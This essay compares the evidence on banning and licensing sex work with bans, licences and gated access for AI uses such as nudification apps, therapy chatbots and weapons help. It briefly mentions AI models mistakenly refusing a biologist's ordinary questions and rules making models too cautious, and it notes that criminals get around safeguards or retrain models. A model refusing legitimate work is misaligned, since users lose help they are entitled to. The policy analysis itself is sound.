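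The American sex trade shows a drawback of financial pressure. *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined what happened after the authorities closed Backpage in 2018. It found that complex payment systems were among the things making it harder for investigators to gather evidence. Financial pressure also does little against a volunteer who gives software away, although the volunteer has usually started from a model that a company paid to train.

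### If customers can find it, so can the police

US Justice Department officials told GAO that most advertisements for commercial sex are on the ordinary web, and few are on the "dark web", which people can reach only with special software. Platforms succeed by connecting buyers and sellers in the same area, so they have to be easy to find, and some customers wouldn't know how to use the dark web. Moving the market out of sight of the police would therefore also make it hard for most customers to find.

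The argument is sound but incomplete, because investigators who can find a market may still be unable to stop it. When Craigslist removed its "adult" section in 2010, buyers and sellers moved to Backpage. After Backpage closed, they scattered across many sites, and many operators moved their servers and domain registrations abroad. Investigators could still see the advertisements, but they had more trouble collecting evidence about the people behind them.

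Nudification websites also have to be easy to find, because they need a steady supply of customers. That is why a journalist could list the ten most popular and test them. A foreign operator may ignore a letter from a German regulator, but the regulator at least knows how to contact the operator.

The findability argument mostly fails for software that a person runs alone. A man with an image model on his own computer doesn't need to meet a seller, answer an advertisement or pay anything more. He had to find the file once, and the police could have found it then too. After that, he is likely to become visible only if he shares the pictures or someone searches his computer. Removing the download page can stop newcomers, especially those without much technical skill, but it doesn't affect copies that people already have. The argument therefore supports bans on supplying such software much better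 than bans on using it at home.

### Acts that no one should license

A licence is official permission, and some acts are so wrong that no government should permit them on any terms. No registration or record-keeping could make it acceptable to generate sexual images of real children or to undress a woman in a photograph against her will. This argument, like Amnesty's argument from sex workers' rights, does not depend on *s* or *m*. Someone who accepts it could support a ban that reduced harm only slightly.

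This view is strongest when the person wronged has not consented. In sex work, consent is itself disputed. The Swedish inquiry considered the distinction between voluntary and involuntary prostitution irrelevant, while the European Court declined to decide whether prostitution can ever be consensual. The French human rights commission asked why, if buying sex is a form of violence, the law treats it as a minor offence. A first-time buyer in France faces a fine of at most €1,500.

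For AI, the argument justifies a short list of bans. AI Now Institute also wants to forbid using AI to replace public school teachers or to help extract oil and gas. There may be good reasons for those bans, but whether to adopt them is an ordinary policy dispute, and a government could reasonably prefer to set conditions on these uses. Even for the most serious wrongs, a government that decides an act should be illegal still has to decide whom to punish and how to treat a witness who has broken the law.

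### Punishing suppliers and protecting users

For many AI products, it would make more sense to reverse the purchase ban and punish only the supplier, because the customer is the weaker party and knows what went wrong. Suppose a country bans chatbots that pose as therapists. It could fine the companies that supply them and promise not to penalize users. A user whose chatbot encouraged her to stop taking her medication could then hand over the conversation without risking a penalty.

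Such a promise should cover the forbidden use but not harm the user deliberately did to someone else, and it should apply only if she comes forward before investigators contact her. Reports should go to an office that cannot punish her. An employer could likewise forbid unapproved chatbots but guarantee that nobody will lose their job for promptly reporting a leak.

Nudification does not fit this model well because the user is usually a wrongdoer. Full immunity would let a man escape punishment by confessing. The law could instead protect the woman in the picture and any classmate or colleague who received it, and offer the man a lighter sentence if he helps identify the supplier.

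People also have to trust the promise of protection. France's 2016 law created a protection scheme for victims of trafficking or pimping who were in danger, but nobody had used it by the end of 2019.

### Weighing lost uses against prevented misuse

Bans also stop people from doing useful things. Anderljung and Hazell call this the *misuse-use tradeoff* and propose judging a restriction by two ratios. The *value ratio* is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of good uses. The *targetedness ratio* compares how strongly the restriction affects each:

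targetedness = % of misuse harm prevented ÷ % of good-use value lost

One sentence in their paper inverts this fraction, but in their equation and later discussion, a higher number is better. Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented divided by the value lost, so a result above 1 means the restriction does more good than damage.

The numbers in this example are invented, and the units could be pounds or any other measure of value.

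| | General image tool, banned | General image tool, filtered | Nudification tool, banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of good uses | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Harm from misuse | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Good-use value lost | 90% (900) | 5% (50) | 90% (9) |
| Misuse harm prevented | 60% (240) | 50% (200) | 60% (240) |
| Value ratio | 0.4 | 0.4 | 40 |
| Targetedness ratio | 0.67 | 10 | 0.67 |
| Product | 0.27 | 4 | 27 |

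Banning the general tool is not worthwhile, because it destroys 900 units of value to prevent 240 units of harm. A filter prevents slightly less harm and destroys only a small fraction as much value. The ban on the nudification tool is just as badly targeted, but this hardly matters because the tool has so little good use. Anderljung and Hazell give DeepNude, an early nudification app, as an example of a capability it would be better not to have at all.

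Displacement changes the results because the misuse that remains can become more harmful. Suppose the filter stops half the misuses, but the other half move to tools that make them twice as harmful. The filter then prevents no harm, and its product falls from 4 to zero. If the remaining misuses also became twice as harmful after the nudification ban, which stops 60% of misuses in this example, the ban would still prevent 80 units of harm at a cost of 9.

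The test is less suited to workplace bans. Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional, which leaves out accidents such as a police officer failing to notice that a chatbot has changed his report. Anyone judging a workplace ban would need to count those accidents as harm and allow for staff who keep doing the same useful work on their own phones. In that case, the employer keeps most of the benefit but has less protection against mistakes.

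## The view that risky uses should be licensed instead of banned

Supporters of licensing want to allow risky uses of AI under licenses that carry duties, and to punish people who operate without one. They expect most people to get a license, which would let inspectors see what they do and leave the police free to concentrate on unlicensed users.

Supporters of licensing also expect penalties to deter more people when there is a legal alternative. Suppose using a forbidden tool is worth £100 to someone. Under a ban, he stops only if the expected penalty (the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught) is more than £100. Now suppose a licensed version is worth £90 to him and the paperwork costs him £20. He would gain £70 from the licensed version, so he gives up the illegal tool once the expected penalty passes £30. But he has switched instead of stopping, so the licence reduces harm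 only if licensed use is safer.

### Lee and Persson's model of the sex trade

The economists Samuel Lee and Petra Persson developed this argument about sex work in *Human Trafficking and Regulating Prostitution* (2013). They asked which law would best reduce forced prostitution without ending voluntary prostitution.

The model has two kinds of seller. Voluntary sellers leave if the pay falls too low compared with what they could earn elsewhere. Coerced sellers can't leave, so their number depends on how much traffickers can make from them. Some buyers don't care whether a seller is coerced, and others care but can't tell.

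A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the model works. Voluntary sellers will work if they keep at least €100 per sale. Forcing someone to sell sex costs a trafficker at least €20 per sale, including the risk of prison for trafficking, and often much more. Illegal sellers and illegal buyers each face an expected penalty of €30.

If sex work is legal and needs no licence, the price settles at €100, because a higher price would attract more voluntary sellers and a lower one would make them leave. Any trafficker whose costs are below €100 makes a profit.

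Under full criminalisation, voluntary sellers want €130 to make up for the risk, so the price rises to €130. A trafficker faces the same €30 penalty but also collects the higher price, so he still keeps €100. Some buyers drop out, but voluntary sellers bear all the lost sales. The price can fall and make trafficking less profitable only when no voluntary sellers remain. Bisschop, Kastoryano and van der Klaauw (2017), in *Street Prostitution Zones and Crime*, report the same conclusion from the full model, where criminalisation reduces trafficking, compared with a free legal market, only after it has eliminated voluntary prostitution.

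A purchase ban has much the same effect in this example. The buyer bears the risk, the seller still needs €100, and the trafficker still keeps €100. Shah notes that the model also predicts violent clients will be more likely than others to stay in the market.

A licence separates voluntary sellers from coerced ones. Voluntary sellers pass a background check and sell legally for €100. A coerced seller can't pass the check, so her trafficker sells illegally at the same price, faces the €30 penalty, and keeps only €70. Traffickers whose costs are above €70 leave the market, and voluntary sellers take their customers.

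Lee and Persson's preferred policy adds a ban on buying unlicensed sex. If licensed sex costs €100 and buying from an unlicensed seller carries an expected penalty of €60, nobody will pay her more than €40. After his own penalty, the trafficker keeps €10, which is less than the cheapest coercion costs him. Buyers who care about coercion can also use the licence to avoid it.

| Law | Price the seller receives | What a trafficker keeps | Who leaves the market |
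|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, no licence | €100 | €100 | Nobody |
| Full criminalisation | €130 | €100 | Voluntary sellers |
| Purchase ban | €100 | €100 | Voluntary sellers |
| Licence | €100 | €70 | Some traffickers |
| Licence, plus a penalty for buying outside it | €100 licensed, €40 unlicensed | €10 | All traffickers |

The example assumes, unrealistically, that the licence is free. If fees and lost time come to €10 per sale, the legal price rises to €110, and under a licence alone the trafficker keeps €80 instead of €70. Voluntary sellers will get a licence only if it burdens them less than the risk of a penalty for selling without one, so if fees and lost time exceed €30, they will skip it. The price then rises to €130 and the trafficker keeps €100, as if there were no licence.

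The model also assumes that officials can recognise coercion when someone applies for a licence. The price stays fixed only if many people would sell sex voluntarily for about the same pay. If few would, a ban would start to reduce trafficking sooner.

### Legal street zones in the Netherlands

Between 1983 and 2004, nine Dutch cities opened *tippelzones*, areas where people could buy and sell sex on the street during set hours at night. The cities put them in industrial districts just outside the centre and provided washrooms, clean needles, medical help and supervised places to take clients. In a survey of women working in Nijmegen's zone, 95% said they felt safer there, although 27% had suffered abuse in the previous year. Most of the women also saw private clients elsewhere during the day.

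Bisschop and colleagues compared recorded crime in the 25 largest Dutch cities from 1994 to 2011, using cities without zones as controls. Sexual abuse and rape fell by 30 to 40% in the first two years after a zone opened. Theft and public-order offences did not change, so a general crackdown on crime probably doesn't explain the fall. The data cover all recorded victims in each city, so they can't show how much of the fall was among sex workers.

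These results support having a legal channel more than licensing it. Only some of the zones required a licence, and the early fall was about as large in zones that anyone could use. Most of the fall had faded by the third year in both kinds of zone. In the two cities that required licences from the start, Heerlen and Eindhoven, recorded sexual abuse (though not rape) stayed about a quarter lower. Drug crime also fell by about a quarter there, but the police had made drug arrests around the zones a lower priority, so some of that fall may reflect fewer recorded offences rather than less crime.

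Adding licences later may have made things worse. Several cities did this in the 2000s, when growing numbers of women from Eastern Europe were working in their zones. In the main estimate for medium-sized cities, recorded sexual abuse then rose by about half, but the figure is imprecise, and in other versions of the analysis the rise could be due to chance. Bisschop and colleagues point out that the cities with licences from the start gave one to every street worker they knew of and kept out newcomers. The cities that added licences later expelled women who already worked in the zone.

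Nijmegen did so in September 2007. The number of different women using its zone fell from more than 80 a month to about 35, and the average number of clients fell by about a third. Bisschop and colleagues take the fall in both as a sign that part of the trade moved underground, though some clients may have stopped buying sex. Women turned away from the zones had few legal alternatives, because brothels and window prostitution also required licences.

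### Health checks in Nevada and Ecuador

Nevada's legal brothels must have their workers tested regularly for sexually transmitted infections, and Shah credits the tests with helping to keep infections low. Licensing doesn't seem to reduce the workers' income much. In the estimates Shah reviews, they earn about $4,000 a week, close to what Americans who sell sex online earn, though the estimates come from different studies.

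But only about 500 people work in Nevada's legal brothels, and Shah's best guess is that the whole country has around a million sex workers. Testing can protect the people inside a licensed system even when almost everyone works outside it. It can also protect public health. Shah cites evidence that Victorian England reduced syphilis by registering sex workers, testing them and forcibly isolating those with the disease, though few people would now accept such measures.

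In Ecuador, sex workers in brothels, bars and nightclubs need a health card called a *carnet*. In a draft of *Sex Work and Infection*, Gertler and Shah (2007) report that getting the card cost about $25, and keeping it required a check-up every 8 to 15 days at about $2 a visit, plus regular tests for HIV, syphilis, chlamydia and herpes. Those fees added up to roughly $90 to $135 a year. The time was probably a bigger burden, because towns often had only one clinic and each of the 24 to 46 visits a year could take most of a day. The first fine for working without a valid card was about $20, so a woman whom the police seldom caught could save both money and time by going without a card.

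Gertler and Shah surveyed about 3,000 sex workers in eight cities and compared places where the police checked cards more and less often. They argue that the police did not choose where to check based on disease, since the cities that enforced this rule most also enforced food hygiene and other rules most. In the published study, Gertler and Shah (2011) found that more enforcement in brothels increased the chance that a sex worker had ever had an infection. Some women without cards left for the street, where the work was riskier. The brothel result is less secure because they had found no significant effect in the 2007 draft.

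Both versions found that more enforcement on the street reduced infections. It moved some women into brothels, and it raised street prices, which reduced the number of clients. This fits the licensing argument, since penalties for working outside the legal sector pushed some women into it. But the police visited brothels more often than the street, and a brothel raid could push women without cards onto the street.

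### Germany's register

Since July 2017, Germany has required people who sell sex to register in person and attend health counselling. By the end of 2019, 40,369 people had a valid registration. The number fell during the pandemic and had recovered to only 32,300 by the end of 2024, according to *Evaluation des ProstSchG* (2025), a presentation by KFN, the criminological institute that evaluated the law for the government.

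Nobody knows how many people should have registered. The German government told parliament in *Evaluierung des Prostitutionsgesetzes, des Prostitutionsschutzgesetzes und des effektiven Schutzes Prostituierter* (Bundesregierung, 2019) that it had assumed 200,000 sex workers when estimating the cost of complying with the law. It warned that all such figures were very uncertain and said it had no estimate of how many people were working unregistered. Members of parliament cited an estimate of up to 400,000 in a question that the government answered (Bundesregierung, 2023). The 32,300 registrations would be 16% of the lower figure and 8% of the higher one, or 40% if the true number were only 80,000.

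Low registration limits how much a licensing system can reduce harm, even if it works well for those who join. Suppose 16% of sex workers register and this halves the harm they suffer, so that total harm falls by 8%. The law could also make work more dangerous for the unregistered, for instance by pushing them away from inspected brothels, and a 10% rise in the harm they suffer would cancel the whole gain.

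The official evaluators were more positive, and KFN (2025) concluded that the law had had "considerable success". They found strong signs that registration teaches people their rights, tells them about health risks and shows them where to get help, and that conditions in authorised brothels have improved. Sex workers who had attended the interviews rated the officials' respectfulness at about 4.5 out of 5 on average. The evaluators surveyed more than 2,300 sex workers in 17 languages, but could not tell how representative they were because the whole population is unknown.

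KFN also found that registration rarely identifies victims of trafficking or exploitation. They thought one likely reason was that officials in small municipalities handle too few cases to gain experience. Lee and Persson's policy depends on coerced sellers failing the licensing check. If a trafficker can get the woman he controls registered, the licence protects his business and reassures buyers who would want to avoid coerced sellers.

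The register also has little reach online. Clients and sellers increasingly make contact through websites, which the law barely covers, and officials find it hard to detect brothels operating without a permit.

### Licensed access to powerful AI models

AI companies now limit access to some dangerous abilities in a similar way. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two versions of the same underlying model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. Fable is generally available and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. It lets people and companies who verify their identity use OpenAI's models for security work that would otherwise be restricted.

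Such schemes address the problem that defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing. A security engineer may want a model to find a flaw in a hospital's software to fix it, and a criminal may want the same flaw found to break in. A company with one version for everybody has to help both or refuse both. If it can give the engineer access through a separate application, it can refuse everyone else more strictly without losing as much useful work, which makes the restriction better targeted, in Anderljung and Hazell's terms.

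Lee and Persson's price mechanism applies less well here. Their traffickers lose money because they compete with licensed sellers for buyers, but a hacker doesn't compete with a hospital's security team for customers. He loses out only if the team uses its better access to fix a flaw before he finds it.

These are also companies' rules, not laws. Someone whom Anthropic turns away can usually take the same request to another provider without breaking any law, so there is no penalty for avoiding the licensed channel. A government could add one, perhaps by forbidding other providers to offer the same abilities to customers they have not checked, but it would have much less control over open-weight models. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) warn in *Mapping AI Policy* that measures which decentralise AI may make enforcement harder. A licence has the same effect if it sends people to models on their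 own computers.

People who have a legitimate purpose but don't meet the conditions for a licence are likely to work without one. A freelance researcher who doesn't belong to a suitable organisation could download an open-weight model, as could a criminal, and nobody would have a log of what either did with it. For now, both would be using a less capable model, because in late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest hosted ones. If that gap closes, people will have less reason to apply for a licence.

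### Age checks on pornography sites

Age checks are a useful test of whether putting a condition on access drives people elsewhere, as a ban does. Since Louisiana's law took effect in January 2023, many American states have required pornography sites to verify that visitors are adults. Adults can still legally watch pornography once they prove their age.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang et al., 2025) examined how state age-verification laws affected Google searches. The researchers registered their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards. They compared each state that had a law with a mix of states that didn't, weighted to match its past searches. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by 51%, while searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by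 48%. Searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another state, had risen by 24%.

So conditions can displace people too. The percentages don't show how many people moved, because they start from different totals. If people had originally searched for the complying site 100 times and the other site 50 times, the first would have lost 51 searches and the second gained 24, less than half of the number lost. The data also cover searches rather than visits, and don't show how old anyone was. The laws could have kept out many children while adults switched sites, or the reverse.

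The comparison with licensing has another weakness. Pornhub, the largest complying site, blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages, so adults there could not use it even if they were willing to prove their age. The study therefore shows what happens when the best-known legal supplier leaves, which may be worse than what happens when it stays and asks for proof of age.

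### What makes people use the legal channel

The German survey is the best evidence on why people avoid a licence, because it includes answers from people who had not registered. Of the 506 who answered, 45% did not want an authority to have a record that they sold sex, 35% feared the office would not protect their data, and 31% worried that other people might find out. Only 8% said registration cost too much. Some did not know they had to register (16%) or where to do it (13%), and 11% expected nobody would check. Respondents could give several reasons and were not a random sample, but they cited privacy far more often than cost.

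KFN recommends that authorities be barred almost entirely from passing on registration data. One purpose of the law was to help the tax authorities, and KFN criticises secondary aims like this for distracting from protection. Someone might accept a confidential health interview but refuse to register if the tax office will be told.

The same concern applies to AI. A company that logs every conversation can investigate misuse, but the logs may contain a patient's illness, a client's secrets or a journalist's source. More logging can also leave overseers knowing less if it drives users away from the licensed service. If 30% of users would accept a service that logs everything, overseers would see 30% of all use. If 80% would accept a service that logs only half of what they do, overseers would see 40%. The lighter rule is better for oversight in this hypothetical case, unless the half it misses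 contains most of the serious misuse.

Money and time mattered more in Ecuador, where the card took up so many working days. Delay could also lead employees to use AI without approval. An employee with a report due on Friday won't wait three months for her employer to approve a chatbot if she has one on her phone. An employer could approve common tools in advance, or give provisional access to new ones while it checks them.

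The legal option also has to offer what people want. Nevada's brothels pay about as well as online sex work. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first among the models it tested in November 2026, so most users lose little by choosing the version with safeguards. But a biologist whose ordinary questions it mistakenly refuses has a reason to look elsewhere. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that strict rules could make models too cautious to help with complex or sensitive topics, which would limit their use in research and teaching.

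Better privacy or lower fees don't help people who are not allowed to apply. Some sex workers in Germany cannot register because of their immigration status, and KFN note that this also denies them the help that comes with registration. In the survey, 10% of those who gave reasons for not registering said that they did not meet the requirements, so licensing amounts to a ban for them. The Dutch cities that added licences late also shut out women whose work in the zones the police had tolerated, even though many of them were working illegally. A government that licenses an AI tool already in wide use could avoid shutting out existing users by giving them provisional licences and withdrawing those only for misuse.

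## Which banned AI uses resemble sex work and which do not

New Zealand has decriminalised adult sex work, but under the *Prostitution Reform Act 2003*, anyone who uses threats to make another person sell sex, or hand over money earned from it, still faces up to 14 years in prison. Paying for sex with someone under 18 carries a sentence of up to seven years. A sex worker can refuse a client at any time, even after agreeing.

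Every legal model keeps bans like these, so the findings on hidden harm mostly concern sex work between consenting adults. The seller runs most of the risk and is the main witness if something goes wrong, and banning the work gives the seller a reason to keep quiet.

A ban on coercion doesn't have this effect if the law treats the coerced person as a victim. New Zealand's Act does so explicitly for children, because prosecutors cannot charge anyone under 18 as a party to the offence committed against them. But the Act also lets the authorities deport a migrant on a temporary visa who sells sex, so she has a reason not to report a violent client even though New Zealand has decriminalised sex work.

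### Four questions about a banned use

Four questions help to show whether an AI use is similar enough for the sex-work evidence to apply.

1. Who is harmed? If users run the risk themselves, driving them somewhere more dangerous makes their own position worse. If the harm falls on someone else, the danger to users matters much less.
2. Who can report the harm, and would they be confessing to something by doing so?
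3. What does it cost to switch channel, in money, effort and skill? The cheaper it is, the fewer uses a ban will stop.
4. Who keeps records? Good records let overseers find harm that nobody reports.

In sex work between consenting adults, the seller is most at risk and most likely to report abuse, though a client may also see signs of it. Changing how she works can be hard, since leaving a shared flat may mean losing colleagues who look out for her. Few people keep any records other than advertisements and messages.

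### When the user is the person at risk

AI therapy is one of the banned uses that more closely resemble sex work. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. A 2025 Illinois law prohibits anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, according to the state regulator's announcement, *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (IDFPR, 2025). Licensed professionals may still use AI for administrative work. Violations carry fines of up to $10,000. The law applies to those who provide therapy, so a distressed person who asks a chatbot for help can complain about the answer without admitting to an offence.

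Such a person can switch with almost no effort. Axios' *Illinois blocks AI from being your therapist* (2025) reported that a therapy app called Ash stopped people in Illinois from setting up profiles after the law passed. Anyone it turned away could open ChatGPT instead. OpenAI doesn't market ChatGPT as therapy, but many people use it that way. An article from AEI, an American think tank, calls this a "regulatory blind spot".

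Moving from a banned therapy app to a general-purpose chatbot could be dangerous. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that general-purpose chatbots have not been clinically validated for mental health use. But the comparison with a sex worker driven out of a safer workplace holds only if the banned app was safer, and some were not. In one news report that IDFPR cites, a therapy chatbot advised a made-up user with a past addiction to take "a small hit of meth".

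People in distress also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to the law. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) questioned 202 adults who had sought emotional support from AI and had recently struggled with their mental health. Most already had professional care, and the most common reason they gave for turning to AI was not wanting to burden other people. Those with the most serious problems were the least keen for a chatbot to escalate a crisis. A sex worker who fears arrest might report an attack once that threat is gone, but repealing a ban on AI would do little to make these people speak up.

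Records can make up for some of this silence. Varadarajan and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Only a company that hosts its own model could produce such a figure.

AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners, raise much the same issues for adults, but children are a different matter. In October 2026 New York banned certain "unsafe" chatbot behaviours with children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). A 14-year-old who lies about her age to use a companion may be the only witness to what it tells her, but we can't use research on consenting adults to decide whether she should have access to it. New Zealand's rule against charging minors is worth copying here, because a law can ban companies from offering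 something to children without punishing the children who use it.

Workplace chatbot use resembles sex work less closely. An employee who breaks her firm's ban risks her job, and she is often the only person who knows what happened. But if she pastes a client's file into a public chatbot, the harm falls largely on the client, who never agreed to it and will probably never find out. The sex-work findings on silence therefore apply better here than those on danger to the person breaking the rule.

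*Dream machine* (2026), which covers AI in the creative industries, asserts that workplace bans are "entirely futile" and push use further underground, but it offers no before-and-after comparison. It recommends approved tools whose providers retain no data. That would protect confidential material, but there would be no records unless the employer kept its own.

### When the victim is someone else

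A woman whose colleague makes a fake nude picture of her has taken no part in the transaction, and she breaks no law by complaining. A ban may give her a place to do so. Under the new EU rules, people can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*.

Complaints often failed when the law was less clear. Ana Ornelas interviewed victims for AlgorithmWatch's *Click, Strip, Repeat*. Julie, a journalist in Rio de Janeiro, said the police treated her as though she was overreacting because the photos were fake. Police in the UK told Laura, a sex worker, that they could do little about an AI-generated picture. A new offence could make the law clearer and raise the reporting rate.

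Laura's case also shows that sex workers have a direct stake in how governments regulate AI. All the sex workers Ornelas interviewed had lost income because they had become afraid to advertise in their usual places. One of them, Annie, had to move after an ex-girlfriend sent fake nudes to Annie's family and the images spread online, eventually revealing her address. Sex workers also lose business because AI tools let people make sexual images of a sex worker without paying her, using models trained on pictures that other sex workers made for a living.

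Reporting a fake can be risky for sex workers. Most platforms ask for identifying information before they remove an image, which could expose someone who works under another name. Where selling sex is illegal, a complaint to the police may draw attention to the victim's own work. Prostitution laws can therefore keep some victims from reporting nudification even where it is banned. Ornelas also works for the European Sex Workers' Rights Alliance, so she is not a neutral source, and her interviews can't show how common these problems are. But they fit the wider evidence that sex workers avoid the police.

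The alliance does not oppose regulation. In a statement on pornography policy, ESWA (2026) asked the EU for "rights-based frameworks" on AI-generated content and a focus on harm reduction instead of censorship. The EU's exception for tools whose providers can prove the pictured person's consent raises a practical problem. A sex worker might want to use such a tool on her own photographs, but proving her consent could mean giving her legal name to a company she has no reason to trust. Regulators could ask sex workers how to design a safer way to prove consent. Amnesty International says sex workers should help write the laws that affect them.

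Fraud also has a victim outside the transaction. Victims often notice that they have lost money and can report it, although some are too embarrassed. Because fraud was already a crime, a ban on using AI for it gives fraudsters little new reason to hide. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of how cybercriminals use AI, described their adoption of it in March 2026 as piecemeal. It found that safeguards on mainstream models can make abuse harder to scale up, but that specialist suppliers have the time and skill to get around them or retrain a model. Offenders therefore vary widely in how easily they can switch away from mainstream models.

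AI-generated sexual images of children harm victims who can rarely report the abuse. A child may not know that someone has altered her photograph, so finding these images falls mostly to police, platforms and hotlines. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) discusses an argument, explored by the philosophers Moen and Sterri, that material involving no real child might prevent some offences by providing another outlet. It notes that this argument assumes a parallel with regulated access to drugs. The parallel is poor because people who use drugs take most of the risk themselves, whereas children suffer if the supposed outlet encourages offending. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove abuse images, has reported that some offenders see AI images as a gateway to other abuse material. Sex-work research does not support the argument, because its case for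 fewer bans has always excluded children.

### Help with weapons

Someone who asks a chatbot for help making a weapon has no reason to tell anyone, and there is no victim until the attack. Before then, the only witness may be the company that hosts the model.

A lawsuit over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, involves a similar problem. British Columbia alleges that OpenAI flagged the shooter's ChatGPT conversations but failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI has since tried and failed to keep the conversations from becoming public, according to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*. The allegation is unproven. If it is true, the records existed, but nobody who could have acted on them saw them in time. If the shooter had used a model on a private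 computer, no company could have flagged the conversations.

Sex-work research is of little use here. The main concern in that research is that a ban will stop people from reporting harm, and in this case nobody would have reported it even without a ban.

### Where AI differs from sex work

Even for the uses that match best, five differences affect how much of the evidence carries over.

Software is easy to copy, which makes displacement easier than the sex-work evidence suggests. A programmer can put a deleted model back online in an afternoon, while a brothel owner who moves needs new premises and people willing to work there. But easy copying also lets one website serve millions of people, so closing it may stop more uses at once than closing any brothel could. Safer substitutes can spread quickly for the same reason, since an employer can give all staff an approved chatbot on the same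 day.

The seller of an AI tool is also usually a company. French sex workers who lost clients after the purchase ban said they had to accept men they would once have refused. A nudification company that loses customers may cut its prices, but that does not expose its owners to violence. One of the main ways a purchase ban can make sex work more dangerous therefore does not apply to AI, which makes bans aimed at suppliers easier to justify.

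A company that hosts an AI model can record every exchange, which no brothel could do. In New Zealand, health inspectors may enter brothels to check that they follow the safer-sex rules, but they need consent or a warrant to enter a home, and they don't watch what happens with each client. While people stay on a well-monitored AI service, overseers depend less on reports of harm. But if a ban drives those people to private software, overseers lose more information than they could from a ban on sex work, because the AI service could have recorded everything.

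One rare event may do more harm than thousands of smaller ones. Violence in sex work is common enough for researchers to measure. Platt and colleagues cite research in which between 32% and 55% of women working mostly on the street had experienced violence at work in the past year. By contrast, if an AI-assisted attack that would kill a million people had a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year (both numbers are invented), it would cause an average of 100 deaths a year, and a ban that halved the chance would save 50. Yet a century without an attack would be about 99% likely with or without the ban, so no before-and-after study could detect the benefit. With so many lives at stake, even a slight reduction in the risk is a strong reason for a ban, and a slight increase, caused by pushing attackers to where they are harder to detect, is an equally strong reason against one.

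Sex workers also face stigma and police violence that have no close equivalent among AI users. The review by Platt and colleagues found arbitrary arrest, extortion, forced HIV testing, and physical and sexual violence by police officers. It counted these abuses as repressive policing, along with ordinary arrests, so some of the harm it links to policing comes from officers breaking the law. None of its quantitative studies isolated the effect of a purchase ban or of decriminalisation. According to Amnesty International, the penalties sex workers can face also include deportation and the loss of child custody. An office worker who uses a forbidden chatbot may lose her job, but she is unlikely to fear assault by the person investigating her. The effects measured in sex-work studies will therefore usually overstate the danger that a ban creates for AI users.

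### What each AI use can borrow

The last column of the table lists the sex-work findings worth testing for each use. Even a good match is a reason to look for an effect, but it is little evidence of how large the effect would be.

| Use | Who is harmed | Who can report it | Cost of switching channel | Who keeps records | Findings worth borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex work between consenting adults | Mainly the seller | The seller, sometimes the client | Often high for the seller | Hardly anyone | (The original case) |
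| Workplace chatbots | Clients, the employer and the employee | Mainly the employee | Very low | The provider or employer, if either keeps logs | Fear of punishment silences witnesses |
| AI therapy and companions for adults | The user | Mainly the user | Very low | Usually the provider | People may move somewhere less safe; silence grows if the law punishes users |
| Companions for children | The child | The child or a parent | Low if a false age works | Usually the provider | The law should not punish the minor |
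| Nudification | The person pictured | That person, if she finds out | Low for another website, higher for a private model | The website, if it keeps logs | The trade may move; victims who sell sex may avoid the police |
| Fraud | The person deceived | That person or a bank | Low for specialists, higher for others | Banks and hosted providers | The trade may move; determined offenders may remain |
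| Child abuse imagery | Children | Police, platforms and hotlines, rarely the child | Low for those with technical skill | Hosted providers, if they keep logs | Only the rule that all models forbid involving minors |
| Help with weapons | The public | Only the provider before an attack | Depends on skill and on which models are available | Hosted providers; nobody for a private model | Almost none |

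## Whether banned uses stop or move

In March 2018 the US Congress passed a law, usually called FOSTA, that exposed websites to lawsuits and prosecution for knowingly assisting sex trafficking. Two days later Craigslist took down its personal ads, and two weeks after that the Department of Justice seized Backpage, the country's largest website for sex advertisements. These closures removed the two biggest channels for selling sex, but the rules on selling sex itself, which was already illegal in nearly all of the country, stayed the same.

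### What happened after Backpage closed

In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher studied how the closure of two sites that carried sex ads affected 153 US cities. Every city lost both sites at about the same time, so none could serve as an unaffected comparison. The researchers instead compared cities by how many sex ads per resident they had on the two sites before the closures. Any effect should have been largest in the cities where the sites had been used most.

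Advertising on other sites grew in this pattern. By the seventh month, about 0.73 new ads had appeared elsewhere for every ad a city had lost. Nationally, ads and visits fell immediately but were close to their old levels within six months. More than 75% of the increase went to sites outside the United States, where FOSTA could not reach them.

The same method showed no detectable effect on prostitution arrests, reported trafficking cases, rapes or killings of women. Zeng and colleagues think this is because most of the trade had moved.

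They describe these null results as precise, which is fair for rape but not for homicide. They estimate that the closures reduced killings of women by 1.6%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 23% to a rise of about 20%. Earlier research that they cite found that Craigslist's sex ads reduced killings of women by 10 to 17% when they first appeared, probably because sex workers could screen clients and work indoors. The closures could have undone much of that reduction without the study detecting it.

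Ads are also an imperfect measure of sales. A woman who used to post once on Backpage might now post on three smaller sites, which would make the recovery look more complete than it was.

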